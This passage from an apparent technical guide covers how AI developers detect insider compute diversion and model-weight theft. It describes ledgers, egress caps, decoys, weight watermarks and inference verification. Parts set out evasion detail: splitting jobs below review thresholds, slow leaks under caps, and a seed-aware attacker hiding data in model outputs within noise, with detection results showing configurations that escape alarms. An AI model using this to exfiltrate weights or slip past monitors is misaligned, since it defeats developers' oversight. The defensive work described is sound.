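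The smaller the omission the company wants to find, the more of the training it has to re-run. Suppose it divides the 70-billion-parameter run into 1,000 segments of 2 billion tokens, each taking about 590 accelerator-hours. Re-running 20 segments chosen at random takes about 11,800 accelerator-hours, or 2 percent of the run. If 100 segments are false, the sample has an 88 percent chance of including at least one. If only ten are false, the chance is 18 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would mean re-running about 260 segments, roughly a quarter of the run.

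Storage adds to the cost. Training can resume exactly only if the checkpoint includes the optimiser's state, the running averages used to decide each weight change. A checkpoint of this model could then take up about a terabyte, so 1,000 of them would fill a petabyte. Each is also another copy of the weights to protect. The company can save most of the space by drawing the sample during the run and keeping only the checkpoints at the start and end of each sampled segment, provided the job's owner cannot predict the choice.

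The comparison is difficult because an honest re-run may not match the saved checkpoint exactly. Chips round every result, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and the total rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working together may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and small differences can grow over many training steps.

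The auditor can repeat several honest segments, measure how much the results vary, and investigate only larger differences. Shorter segments give the differences less time to grow but require more checkpoints. The company can also make the chips add numbers in a fixed order, though this slows them somewhat. With any tolerance, a change to the training that moves the weights by less than that amount will pass.

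Re-running sampled segments cannot detect private work done in addition to the full declared training, because every segment will reproduce. It can, however, give a better estimate of how many hours the run should have taken. If the 20 sampled segments take 565 hours each on the same number and arrangement of chips, the whole run should have taken about 565,000 hours plus restarts. A charge of 621,000 hours, which the original range would have allowed, now leaves 56,000 hours to explain.

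### Many small jobs that add up to a large one

Companies usually reserve this kind of scrutiny for large jobs, so an insider may divide one project into jobs that are each too small to attract it. Regulators face the same problem with developers who want to stay below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this tactic compute structuring, after "structuring", the practice of splitting a bank deposit to avoid a report. The jobs may run one after another, each starting from the previous job's partly trained weights, or side by side, exchanging updates. Compute structuring can also involve disguising training as other work, which is the problem that workload classification addresses.

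Suppose a company reviews every job above 10,000 accelerator-hours. Twenty-five jobs of 2,000 hours each would all escape review but total 50,000 hours. At 40 percent utilisation, that is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

Seferis and Fist propose assessing related jobs together. Their method first compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It classifies a job that exceeds all three as training, and one that exceeds only one or two as potential training. For each customer's jobs in these two categories, it adds up the operations of those that ran in sequence, then of simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data, and finally of both groups combined. If a total is too high or the work too fast, a person inspects the customer.

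They argue for this method by working through possible cases and have not tested it on records of real jobs. It is also designed for far larger models than an insider would need. To catch a run of more than 10²⁶ operations that has been split into parts, they suggest examining jobs of 10²⁴ operations or more. The entire 70-billion-parameter run in the earlier example needs fewer than 10²⁴, so a company would have to set its thresholds much lower and accept more innocent matches.

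The method's assumption about time fits insiders poorly too. It assumes a developer wants a new model within about 18 months, and it counts as successful if it forces a delay of three years or more, since the model would then be out of date. Someone who takes compute a little at a time may accept a smaller model or a longer wait. A company should therefore keep running totals over long periods rather than rely on a limit on speed.

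A company has better ways to link jobs than a cloud provider, which is supposed to know little about its customers' work. The company can record which job wrote each checkpoint and which later job read it, so that a chain of 25 jobs appears as one project even if different accounts submitted them. Similarity hashes can link jobs that run the same program. These links also save software from having to consider every possible combination of jobs, of which there are more than a billion for just 30 jobs.

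Legitimate work often looks like structuring. Researchers try dozens of settings in small jobs, and a time limit like the one on Meta's clusters means that any longer training run has to be split into a chain of jobs. The owner therefore needs to check whether one declared project covers the jobs' combined compute.

Jobs that run side by side are harder to link if they rarely communicate. Ordinary training exchanges updates after almost every step. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this communication about 500-fold, though only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. They think the remaining traffic would still be visible and regular in a frontier run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expresses less confidence. It cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and warns that developers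 could lengthen the interval or mask the pattern.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers split training relatively straightforward to detect within a single cloud provider, which can see all its own data centres, but much harder to detect across several providers. A company that owns its cluster therefore has the easier task. One that rents from several providers has to combine their usage records itself, which it can do because it is a customer of each.

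### Use of the company's own models

An insider can also divert compute by running a model the company already has, which may take so few chips that no compute ledger would show it. Running a model requires only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter for each token. A 70-billion-parameter model would take about four accelerator-hours to process 10 million tokens if the chips achieved 10 percent of their peak speed. That is millions of words, which could be months of work for an outside client.

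The company should therefore count tokens separately, using three records. The inference servers count the tokens they process. The gateway, the program that passes requests to the servers, logs who sent each request. A list of approved projects shows who may use which model, for what purpose and up to what amount.

Suppose the servers count 5 billion tokens in a day, the gateway's log accounts for 4.95 billion, and 4.93 billion of those belong to approved projects. The servers processed 50 million tokens without a logged request. Automatic health checks, which send test prompts, might explain most of them, and an interruption in logging might explain more. Any still unexplained may mean that someone bypassed the gateway. Another 20 million tokens were logged with a sender but no valid project. Some will belong to recently expired projects, but every request needs an owner, including those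 from automated programs.

The counts have to cover the same things. One system may count only the text the model generates while another also counts the prompt, and a server that reuses a stored prompt may not count it again. Staff can find the usual difference by sending a known number of test requests through the gateway and comparing all three records.

Someone might also load a copy of the weights on chips reserved for research, where no inference server counts usage. Telemetry is more useful in that case. If a job declared as training shows long periods of inference, that needs an explanation, though often the job is simply doing reinforcement learning.

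If an employee with an approved project stays within its allowance but uses the model for private work, all three records agree, and the evidence is in the text of the requests. The company could have reviewers from outside the project read a small random sample of requests and compare them with the approved purpose. Re-running sampled requests has a different use, since it can reveal information hidden in the model's responses. The company should tell staff about the sampling beforehand, because requests may contain personal or confidential material and because knowing about it may deter misuse.

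## Tracking copies of weights, access to them and transfers out

Someone who copies a model's weights can run it on other machines, where the company can't count tokens or review samples of the requests. To catch that person, the company has to notice either the files being opened or the data leaving its network. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its controls on both in May 2025.

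### Anthropic's controls and the insiders they leave out

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3. It introduced more than 100 new security controls, two of which deal directly with copying.

Under two-party control, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Egress bandwidth controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It expected to lower the limits until it was very difficult to copy the weights out unnoticed, even for an attacker who had already broken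 into much of the network.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders but excludes sophisticated insiders and those working under a state's influence. Insiders are classed by access rather than skill. Anyone who has permanent access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated, while a basic insider has neither. Sophisticated insiders are the employees best placed to copy the weights. Two-party control still applies to them, but Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 protects the weights against them.

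Before 14 May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's published change history. Anthropic called the revision minor. How much it widened the exclusion depends on how many employees can request access to systems that process weights, and Anthropic does not explain in its definition what counts as such a system. If every machine on which researchers run the models directly counts, the exclusion could cover much of the technical staff.

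When Anthropic announced ASL-3, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. In a Risk Report published in February 2026, it judged theft of its weights very challenging for most attackers, but that judgement still excluded sophisticated insiders, as well as anyone backed by a nation state.

### A register of every copy

To notice an extra copy of the weights, a company needs a list of the copies that should exist. RAND warned that one poorly protected copy is enough for a theft, however good the rest of the security is.

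Training produces many copies of the weights. If the 12-day run in the earlier example saved a checkpoint of about a terabyte every two hours, it would produce 144 of them. Nobody could keep a list of them by hand, so the storage system should add an entry whenever a job saves a checkpoint and update that entry until someone deletes the file.

| Stage | What to record | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
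| Creation | Time, size, hash, location, and the job that saved the file | A training job in the scheduler |
| Copying or moving | Old and new locations, reason, hash of the new copy | An approved move |
| Permission | Everyone who may read the copy or ask to | Current staff and projects |
| Grant | Person, purpose, approver, start and end times | A declared piece of work |
| Read | Account, machine, program, files and number of bytes | A grant still in force |
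| Deletion | Who ordered it, when, and the storage system's confirmation | No remaining file or backup |

The register identifies each copy by its cryptographic hash, which depends on the file's contents, not its name. A search program can therefore find copies of the weights by hashing large files throughout the company, even if the copies have been renamed. Large checkpoints usually consist of many files, so each file needs its own hash.

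A hash search will miss a copy that has been compressed, encrypted or converted to another format, so staff should also look for unexplained large files. The record of reads is a better safeguard, because making any copy requires reading the original.

Deleting a copy needs as much care as creating one, because people stop looking for a copy once the register lists it as deleted. The company can encrypt each copy with a separate key and destroy the key when it deletes the copy. Any forgotten backup of that copy is then unreadable, unless someone has kept the key.

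If a cloud provider hosts the model, the register has to include the provider's copies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the provider's systems. The essay interprets Anthropic's policy as a promise to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its models, and says Anthropic probably could not do this. Anthropic says these companies must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and access logs.

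The disagreement is partly about whether a provider's administrators can read the weights while a machine is using them. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but the machine has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data in memory during the calculation. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported it as the next step, although in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for everyday use with these models.

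### Matching reads to reasons

When someone has permanent access to the weights, theft is hard to recognise because all of their reads look legitimate. If people have to request access for a few hours at a time, a read outside those hours stands out, even if the person could easily have obtained permission.

Requiring a second person to approve access makes it harder for someone with one stolen password to reach the weights. But the approver sees only the stated reason for the request, not what happens after the file opens. A researcher can get approval for real work and make a private copy in the same session. Two colluding colleagues can approve each other's requests. The grant should therefore specify which machine and program may read the files, and someone outside the team should later compare the grant with the read log.

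Reconciliation means matching every read to an approved need and every stored copy to an entry in the register. For example, the storage system might log 1,260 reads of one model's files in a week. Of these, 1,200 match the start-up records of inference servers, which load the weights whenever they start, and another 48 match approved training and evaluation jobs. Of the remaining 12, seven came from the program that recalculates hashes and three from a job that ran an hour past the end of its grant. The last two have no grant, and someone should ask about them that day.

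Staff can miss discrepancies if they compare only the total number of copies in the register with the total found in a search. Suppose the register lists 61 copies and the search finds 63. The totals differ by two, but one listed copy could be missing and three unlisted ones found, making four discrepancies that each need an explanation.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Pattern it suggests |
|---|---|---|
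| Someone reads a whole checkpoint without a grant | Emergency repair, lost start-up record | Abrupt |
| Two complete reads under a grant that needed one | The first load failed | Abrupt |
| A large unplanned transfer soon after an approved read | Urgent move to another data centre | Abrupt |
| One person reads a few different files of the same checkpoint each day | Step-by-step debugging | Protracted |
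| Repeated grants for the same reason, with no resulting work | A long or failed project | Protracted |
| Unregistered files building up on an internal machine | A researcher's working copy | Gathering for a later abrupt removal |
| A copy listed as deleted is still readable | Failed clean-up | Either |

Slow copying is easier to detect if the company tracks how much of a checkpoint each person has read over time. Suppose a one-terabyte checkpoint consists of 200 files of five gigabytes each. Someone who reads two new files a day will have read all of them after 100 days, without reading an unusual amount on any one day. If the company sets an alarm for anyone who has read a quarter of the files a few at a time, it will go off on about day 25. A researcher studying one part of the model may read as much data, but will mostly reopen the same files.

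### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An egress meter records how much data leaves a network, and an egress cap blocks or slows traffic above a set rate. Network speeds are usually measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, with eight bits to a byte. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so a connection that carries ten billion bits a second can send a terabyte in 800 seconds.

| Transfer rate | Time to send one terabyte | Sent after one hour | Sent after one day |
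|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | All of it | All of it |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 36 gigabytes | 864 gigabytes |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 0.4 gigabytes | 10 gigabytes |

At the fastest rate, the transfer would probably finish before anyone read the alarm, so only an automatic block could stop it. A cap of 10 megabytes a second gives the security team a little time to act. If an alarm goes off in the evening and the team responds 12 hours later, 432 gigabytes will already have been copied out.

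A company can choose its cap from two other numbers:

**Highest safe rate = largest acceptable loss ÷ time needed to notice and stop the transfer**

If an organization is willing to lose a tenth of a one-terabyte checkpoint and can stop a transfer within an hour, it can allow outbound transfers of about 28 megabytes a second. The limit falls to 1.2 megabytes a second if stopping a transfer takes a day, and to about 0.04 megabytes a second (3.3 gigabytes a day) if it takes 30 days.

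An estimate of how long a theft would take should use the smallest version of the model worth stealing. The full checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model is one terabyte, but the weights alone, without the optimiser's state, take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. At 10 gigabytes a day, transferring the weights out would take two weeks, compared with 100 days for the full checkpoint.

### Why daily limits need running totals

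Someone who sends 10 gigabytes a day never exceeds a daily limit of 50, so the company also needs a running total for each person. Suppose an employee normally sends 2 gigabytes a day out of the network, or 60 over 30 days, and the company raises an alarm when anyone sends more than 150 in 30 days. If the employee starts sending an extra 10 gigabytes of the weights each day, the total passes 150 on the tenth day, after 100 gigabytes of them have left.

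The total for each person would miss a transfer spread over several accounts, whether the accounts belong to colleagues working together or one person controls them all. If ten accounts each sent an extra gigabyte a day to the same outside address, none would exceed 90 gigabytes in 30 days, but the address would receive 10 gigabytes a day. A 30-day limit of 50 gigabytes for any unapproved destination would set off the alarm on day six.

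A transfer split across both accounts and destinations might show up only in the total data leaving the protected area. The cumulative sum test from the compute ledger can be used here too, with each day's unexplained gigabytes in place of accelerator-hours. A cap on the total does more than the test because it limits the loss even if nobody notices the transfer. If the systems that store the weights can send out only 10 gigabytes a day in total, a terabyte takes at least 100 days to move, regardless of the number of accounts or destinations.

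Such a low cap is practical only where little data needs to leave. The inference servers in the earlier example processed 5 billion tokens a day. If all of these were output, at about four bytes each, the servers would send customers 20 gigabytes of text a day. At that rate, a terabyte could in principle leave in 50 days without exceeding normal traffic, so detecting weights hidden in ordinary responses requires a separate check of the responses' content.

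Releasing a model also requires large transfers. Copying a one-terabyte model to 20 data centres moves 20 terabytes, which would take more than five years at 10 gigabytes a day. The company can allow the transfers for a release as a planned exception, with a fixed source, destination, set of hashes and time window. Each exception also gives insiders an opportunity to divert weights, and in 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

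RAND found heated disagreement among its experts about limits like these. Some considered them an extremely useful form of prevention that could work without hindering legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. Some of the disagreement may come from picturing different networks. A low cap would disrupt little work on a store of finished checkpoints that only a few programs use, but a great deal on a research cluster that sends out large results all day.

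RAND's SL4 includes limits enforced by hardware. An administrator who can change a software limit could raise it for an hour and lower it again. RAND's SL4 tests also include automated and manual attempts to take the weights out. A company can run such a test with a dummy file the same size as the weights, sending it once in a single transfer and once at 10 gigabytes a day, to see when each alarm goes off. Anthropic describes simulated attacks on its systems but doesn't report how often its egress controls detected them.

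Egress limits do little to protect algorithmic insights, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting insights would restrict daily work more than protecting weights does.

### Drives and physical access

A network meter doesn't record weights being copied onto a portable drive. At a gigabyte a second, copying a terabyte onto a fast drive would take about 17 minutes. Someone could also remove a disk from a server, or take the whole server.

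RAND advises organisations to configure machines to either block communication with unapproved devices or report them, which it considers more reliable than telling staff not to plug anything in. Investigators can also compare the time of a reported connection with the read log. If the same machine read 200 checkpoint files in the next 20 minutes, an abrupt diversion is likely.

The physical rules become stricter with each of RAND's levels. At SL3, staff routinely sweep the premises for unauthorised devices and keep the weights on machines used for nothing else. SL4 bans devices near those machines. At SL5, everyone who enters is supervised, most of the hardware's means of communication are disabled, and even people with approved access should be unable to take large amounts of data out of the room.

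Storage disks need their own register, with serial numbers. Disks fail often in a large cluster, and a failed disk may still contain readable parts of a checkpoint. Staff can compare the disks removed from the servers with those that a separate team destroyed. Encrypting the disks makes a missing one less dangerous, as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

There is plenty of evidence that thieves can succeed by physical routes. RAND cites a data centre in Chicago where attackers overpowered a guard and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. It also cites a press report that a mechanic carried the Stuxnet malware, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, into the plant on a USB device. There is much less evidence that port controls and sweeps stop employees. The routine check at OpenAI found the recorder only after weeks of alleged recording.

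### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a file or system that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to install fake model weights as decoys to detect unauthorised access with high precision. In May 2025, it mentioned honeypots but did not specify whether they included fake weights. RAND lists effective honeypots among the measures for SL3.

Decoys should produce few false alarms because nobody's normal work involves reading a fake checkpoint, whereas many people routinely read real weights. But backup and search programs, including the one that looks for unregistered copies, open every file they find. The company has to exempt those programs from the alarm and then watch the accounts that run them.

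Decoy checkpoints work best against people who don't know where the real weights are. If a storage area contains 20 checkpoints, four of them fake, an intruder who opens three at random has a 51 percent chance of opening at least one fake. An engineer who loads the real model every day knows where it is and has no reason to open anything else, so the chance is close to zero. Decoys are therefore weakest against the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes.

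Decoys are also better at detecting the search than the copying. An insider who explores the storage system for weeks before an abrupt theft might open a decoy early enough for the company to prevent the theft, but someone who slowly copies files from an approved project would never open one. Neither Anthropic's plan nor its 2025 account gives the number of alarms its decoys have raised or how many were genuine, so the claim of high precision rests on reasoning, not published results.

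### Marks that identify a leaked copy

A company can also mark each copy of the weights differently, so that a leaked file can be traced to the copy it came from. One way is to choose 10,000 weights and move each one up or down by an amount too small to affect the model noticeably. Each copy gets its own secret pattern of ups and downs, which the company stores in the register.

If a copy leaks, the company subtracts the original weights from the leaked weights and compares the differences with each pattern. The right pattern should match in all 10,000 places, while a wrong one should match in about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, because each place has an even chance of agreeing. Even if later changes to the weights reduced the right pattern's matches to 5,500, that would still be ten standard deviations above chance.

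The match identifies only the copy the files came from, which doesn't show who took them. This is a problem if the company follows RAND's advice to keep only a few central copies, because hundreds of people and programs may read the same one. To narrow the search, the storage system would have to add a new mark each time it supplied the files, and the read log would have to link that mark to an access grant. Even then, another employee might have taken the files from the approved reader's machine.

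The company also has to obtain the leaked file, which is easy if someone posts it publicly. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. If a thief keeps the weights on a private server, the owner has no file to compare. Some marks instead make a model give a distinctive answer to a secret question, which the owner can test if the thief offers the model to customers.

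A mark cannot stop a copy from leaving. It works equally well whether an insider copies the weights all at once or gradually, provided that all the pieces come from the same marked copy. While an employee is at the company, a mark is mainly useful as a deterrent, since an insider who expects the company to trace a leak has more to lose. Anthropic's 2025 account does not mention marks, and the calculation above shows only that identification is possible in principle.

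### The cost to researchers

To counter insider threats at SL3, RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few central places, authorising fewer people to access them, hardening the software through which people use them, and running an insider-threat programme. It also calls for two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. Much of the burden of these measures falls on researchers, because some of them work with weights every day.

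If 200 researchers each made two access requests a day, and each request took three minutes to approve, approvals alone would take 20 hours of staff time a day. An approver who sees dozens of nearly identical requests is also likely to approve the next one without much thought. If 180 of the researchers could work without opening the files, approvals would take two hours a day, and each request could get more attention.

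How many people can work that way depends on what they do:

- People who test a model's answers need only an inference service.
- People who train it further can submit their data to a service that saves the new checkpoint in central storage and gives them a name for it, not the file.
- Researchers who study the model's internal workings need much closer access. The company can run their programs next to the weights and release only small results, such as a chart or a table.

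The last arrangement protects little if the researcher's program can send out any data. RAND recommends that code with access to the weights offer only simple operations and use as little outside software as possible. These limits make the code easier to check but restrict unusual experiments. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic promised easy-to-use tools that would not give researchers direct access to the weights.

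Complete isolation is the most burdensome control. Under RAND's SL5, weights that are not in public use stay on a network with no outside connection. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it might eventually have to isolate its weights and saw egress limits as a step towards that. A year later, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It still planned to research this, including through a mock secure research environment, but had postponed the target for the first phase from May to September 2026 to concentrate on more general security improvements.

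The roadmap also sets a goal that could cover the insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by both human and AI insiders. This could make reconciliation much less laborious, because a model could compare thousands of reads with their stated reasons. It would also put much of the information about the company's work in one place. The goal is a statement of intent that the company may revise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, retains both the roadmap and the Risk Reports.

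People with legitimate access have misused Anthropic's models without taking the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic closed it within a day of an outside tip in April 2026 and found that nobody had taken any weights. A register of copies of the weights could not have revealed this misuse, but comparing token use with approved projects might have.

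Anthropic's documents describe controls that the company has installed or intends to install. An outsider would also need the results of test thefts, including slow ones by people with approved access, to judge how likely the company is to catch an insider. The documents do not show what controls other developers, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have.

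## Checking model outputs for hidden leaks of weights

A company can put a very low cap on data leaving a store of finished checkpoints, but an inference server has to send responses to users all day. Someone who controls the server could hide other data, including pieces of the weights, in ordinary-looking responses, a technique called steganography. An egress meter would show nothing unusual, so the company has to check the responses themselves.

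A reader discussing the online essay *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimated that a large developer's data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day, and that a frontier model's weights also take up 1 to 10 terabytes. The essay's author largely agreed. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from companies' public statements, but it suggests that one day's responses can contain as much data as the whole model.

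*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing the text of responses before it leaves the data centre. Language generally compresses much better than weights do, so the company could then lower its egress cap without holding up users. For the most capable models, the paper suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the model only answers short questions from a less capable model, which writes the full response. Some data still has to leave under either arrangement.

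### Re-running a sample of the responses

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, request and seed should therefore get almost the same response, so a company can check a response after the server has sent it by regenerating it.

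Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, used this to test whether a firm that runs models for others is really running the model it advertises. In the same month, November 2025, several of the same researchers published a scheme that applies the idea to hidden leaks. It has four steps:

1. The gateway logs every request and response, together with the seed and the versions of the model and program.
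2. A separate, trusted machine, the verifier, picks a random sample from the log.
3. The verifier runs each sampled request and response through its own copy of the model. For every position, it works out which token the seed should have produced and how plausible the actual token is.
4. Security staff investigate when too many tokens are implausible.

The verifier takes the server's text up to each position and checks only the next token. If it wrote its own response instead, a single different token would change everything after it. Because the verifier already has the whole text, it can process many positions at once. Karvonen and colleagues say that this often gives three to five times the throughput of writing a response.

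In the most common method of picking tokens, the server adds a random amount, fixed by the seed, to each token's score and sends the token with the highest total. The *DiFR* score for a token is:

**Divergence = highest total − total of the token the server sent**

Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 9.40 for "river", 9.38 for "stream" and 4.10 for "piano". If the server sent "river", the divergence is zero. If it sent "stream", the divergence is 0.02, which a rounding difference could explain. "Piano" would give 5.30, which is much harder to explain.

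The November 2025 scheme uses this gap to estimate how likely it is that ordinary noise produced the token. It labels the token safe if noise could plausibly explain it. Otherwise, it labels the token suspicious if the model ranked it near the top before the random amounts were added, and dangerous if the model ranked it lower.

Other methods check the model's internal calculations instead. With *TOPLOC*, the server produces a 258-byte fingerprint of those calculations for every 32 tokens. The method made no errors in its developers' tests. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest server could run any text through the right model and produce a valid fingerprint. A valid fingerprint therefore doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, which could still contain hidden data.

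### Why honest re-runs also differ

Rounding can change a token's score slightly, as it changes the weights when an auditor re-runs training. The rounding depends on the order in which the chips add numbers, which may vary with the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, can amplify the difference because a tiny rounding change may send a token through a different part.

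Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different responses to 1,000 identical requests, even though the server always chose the highest-scoring token. Individual tokens vary much less. In their own tests, over 98 percent of tokens matched when the seed was the same, and where tokens differed there were usually only two or three candidates. Always adding numbers in the same order removes much of the remaining variation, but only if the verifier uses the same hardware and software as the server.

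A verifier is less sensitive when its chips differ from the server's. Karvonen and colleagues compared three models on two types of NVIDIA chip. With mismatched chips, their method still caught large changes, such as a server running a heavily compressed version of the model. For one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it had trouble distinguishing the smallest changes from the normal variation of an honest server. When the hardware and software matched, it detected these small changes reliably after a few thousand tokens.

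The check also finds ordinary faults. In the same tests, the method detected a model compressed to four bits per weight within 300 tokens, and it could detect a simulated bug that affected only 1 percent of tokens. The check is therefore useful to a company even if nobody tries to steal its weights. But an alarm may come from a bad software update, so staff should look for a fault before they suspect a colleague.

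### How much a thief could still send

Tests of the November 2025 scheme used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and 500 requests per model with responses of up to 500 tokens. The tests counted how many different tokens the verifier would accept at each position, which sets an upper limit on what anyone could hide there. They did not simulate a thief. A position can carry one bit if the verifier would accept two tokens there, and nothing if it would accept only one.

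On Qwen3-30B-A3B, checking outputs left less than 0.5 percent of the information capacity responses would otherwise have. A leak that stays within the limit therefore takes at least 200 times as long. If a company sends out 1,000 gigabytes of responses a day, a thief who could use all of it would need one day to move a one-terabyte model. With less than 5 gigabytes a day usable, the same theft would take over 200 days.

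The number of days depends on the ratio of traffic to model size. At 10 terabytes of responses a day, a one-terabyte model would take 20 days to leak, while a 10-terabyte model with one terabyte of daily traffic would take 2,000. In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024), Brown and Mazeika estimated that thieves could compress weights up to 16-fold with little loss, which would cut 200 days to less than two weeks. But a real leak would probably be slower than these figures suggest, because the 0.5 percent is a worst case that assumes the thief's outside partner already knows the model's exact probabilities.

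The researchers gave the false-alarm rate as "less than 0.01 percent" in the paper's abstract and as about 0.01 percent in a later summary. Both figures are per token, so even a rate this low can produce many false alarms. The company whose servers process 5 billion tokens a day would produce 10 million responses a day if all those tokens were output and each response had 500. A verifier that re-ran one in 10,000 of those responses would check 500,000 tokens a day, and a rate of 0.01 percent would produce 50 false alarms.

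### Fast, intermediate and slow leaks

Random sampling removes much of the advantage of stealing slowly. The same company re-runs 1,000 responses a day. Suppose a thief fills some responses entirely with hidden data, and the verifier recognises any such response in its sample. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token holds at most 17.6 bits, so a 500-token response holds at most about 1.1 kilobytes.

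| Leak | Share of responses altered | Time until a 99% chance of sampling one | Most data sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 1 hour | About 50 megabytes |
| Intermediate | 1% | 11 hours | About 50 megabytes |
| Slow | 0.01% | 46 days | About 50 megabytes |

A thief who leaks data slowly avoids detection for much longer but gets no more data out, because the chance of discovery depends on how many altered responses have been sent, not how quickly. Fifty megabytes is 0.005 percent of a one-terabyte checkpoint. The verifier must pick responses unpredictably, or the thief could hide data in the ones that won't be checked.

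Sampling also takes little compute. The scheme's designers estimated that one verification chip could cover about 200,000 chips serving users. This figure assumes at least 1 percent of the responses have been altered, so catching rarer changes as quickly would take more checking.

The table doesn't cover a leak that changes only a few tokens in each response, in ways that ordinary noise also does. A single sampled response can't prove such a leak, so the company has to combine weak evidence from many responses. The November 2025 scheme left each company's security team to decide how to do this.

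### Evidence that accumulates

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that a company can check after every response, with a fixed limit on the chance that it will ever raise a false alarm. CUSUM raises false alarms at some average interval, so it will eventually raise one on a system that runs for years.

In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied an e-process to inference verification. After each response, the verifier updates the evidence:

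**M_j = M_(j−1) × [1 + λ_j × (A_j − q)]**

- **M_j** is the evidence after response number j. It starts at 1.
- **A_j** is 1 if the response contains a telling mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. A mismatch is telling if the token differs from the one the seed should have produced, although the verifier's top two candidates were not close.
- **q** is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest responses contain such a mismatch.
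- **λ_j** sets how strongly the response counts. The verifier chooses it from earlier responses only. It is zero if those responses show no excess of mismatches, and can't exceed 0.5 ÷ q.

If q is 10 percent and λ is at its maximum of 5, a response with a telling mismatch multiplies the evidence by 1 + 5 × 0.9, or 5.5, while a response without one multiplies it by 0.5. Four mismatched responses in a row would raise the evidence from 1 to 5.5, then to about 30, 166 and 915.

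On honest traffic, at most one response in ten contains a telling mismatch, so the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The evidence therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair or worse. Jean Ville proved that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200 coins, however long they play. The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 200, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5 percent. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for the chance that q is too low, which brings the overall bound to 1 percent.

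The threshold for "not close" is a matter of choice. A low threshold includes many mismatches that noise can explain, while a high one includes very few mismatches of any kind. The researchers used seven thresholds and averaged the evidence from them. A single threshold can set off the alarm alone, but only if its evidence reaches 1,400. In the example above, that takes five mismatched responses instead of four.

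They set q from only 125 honest responses per model. By their formula, q would be 5.6 percent even if none of the 125 contained a telling mismatch. A leak that produced such mismatches in 3 percent of responses would then leave no lasting evidence, even though honest traffic might contain no such mismatches. A company with millions of logged responses could set q far lower.

### Results against two kinds of attacker

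Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated two attackers on four open models. One didn't know the seed, so it couldn't tell which token the verifier expected. The other knew the seed and could make its changes look like normal noise, but doing so limited how much data it could hide. They tested this second attacker at three leak rates. For each setting, they drew 1,000 sequences of 250 responses from a pool of 250.

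| Model | Seed unknown: median responses before alarm | Seed known, slow leak: detected | Seed known, intermediate leak: detected | Seed known, fast leak: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

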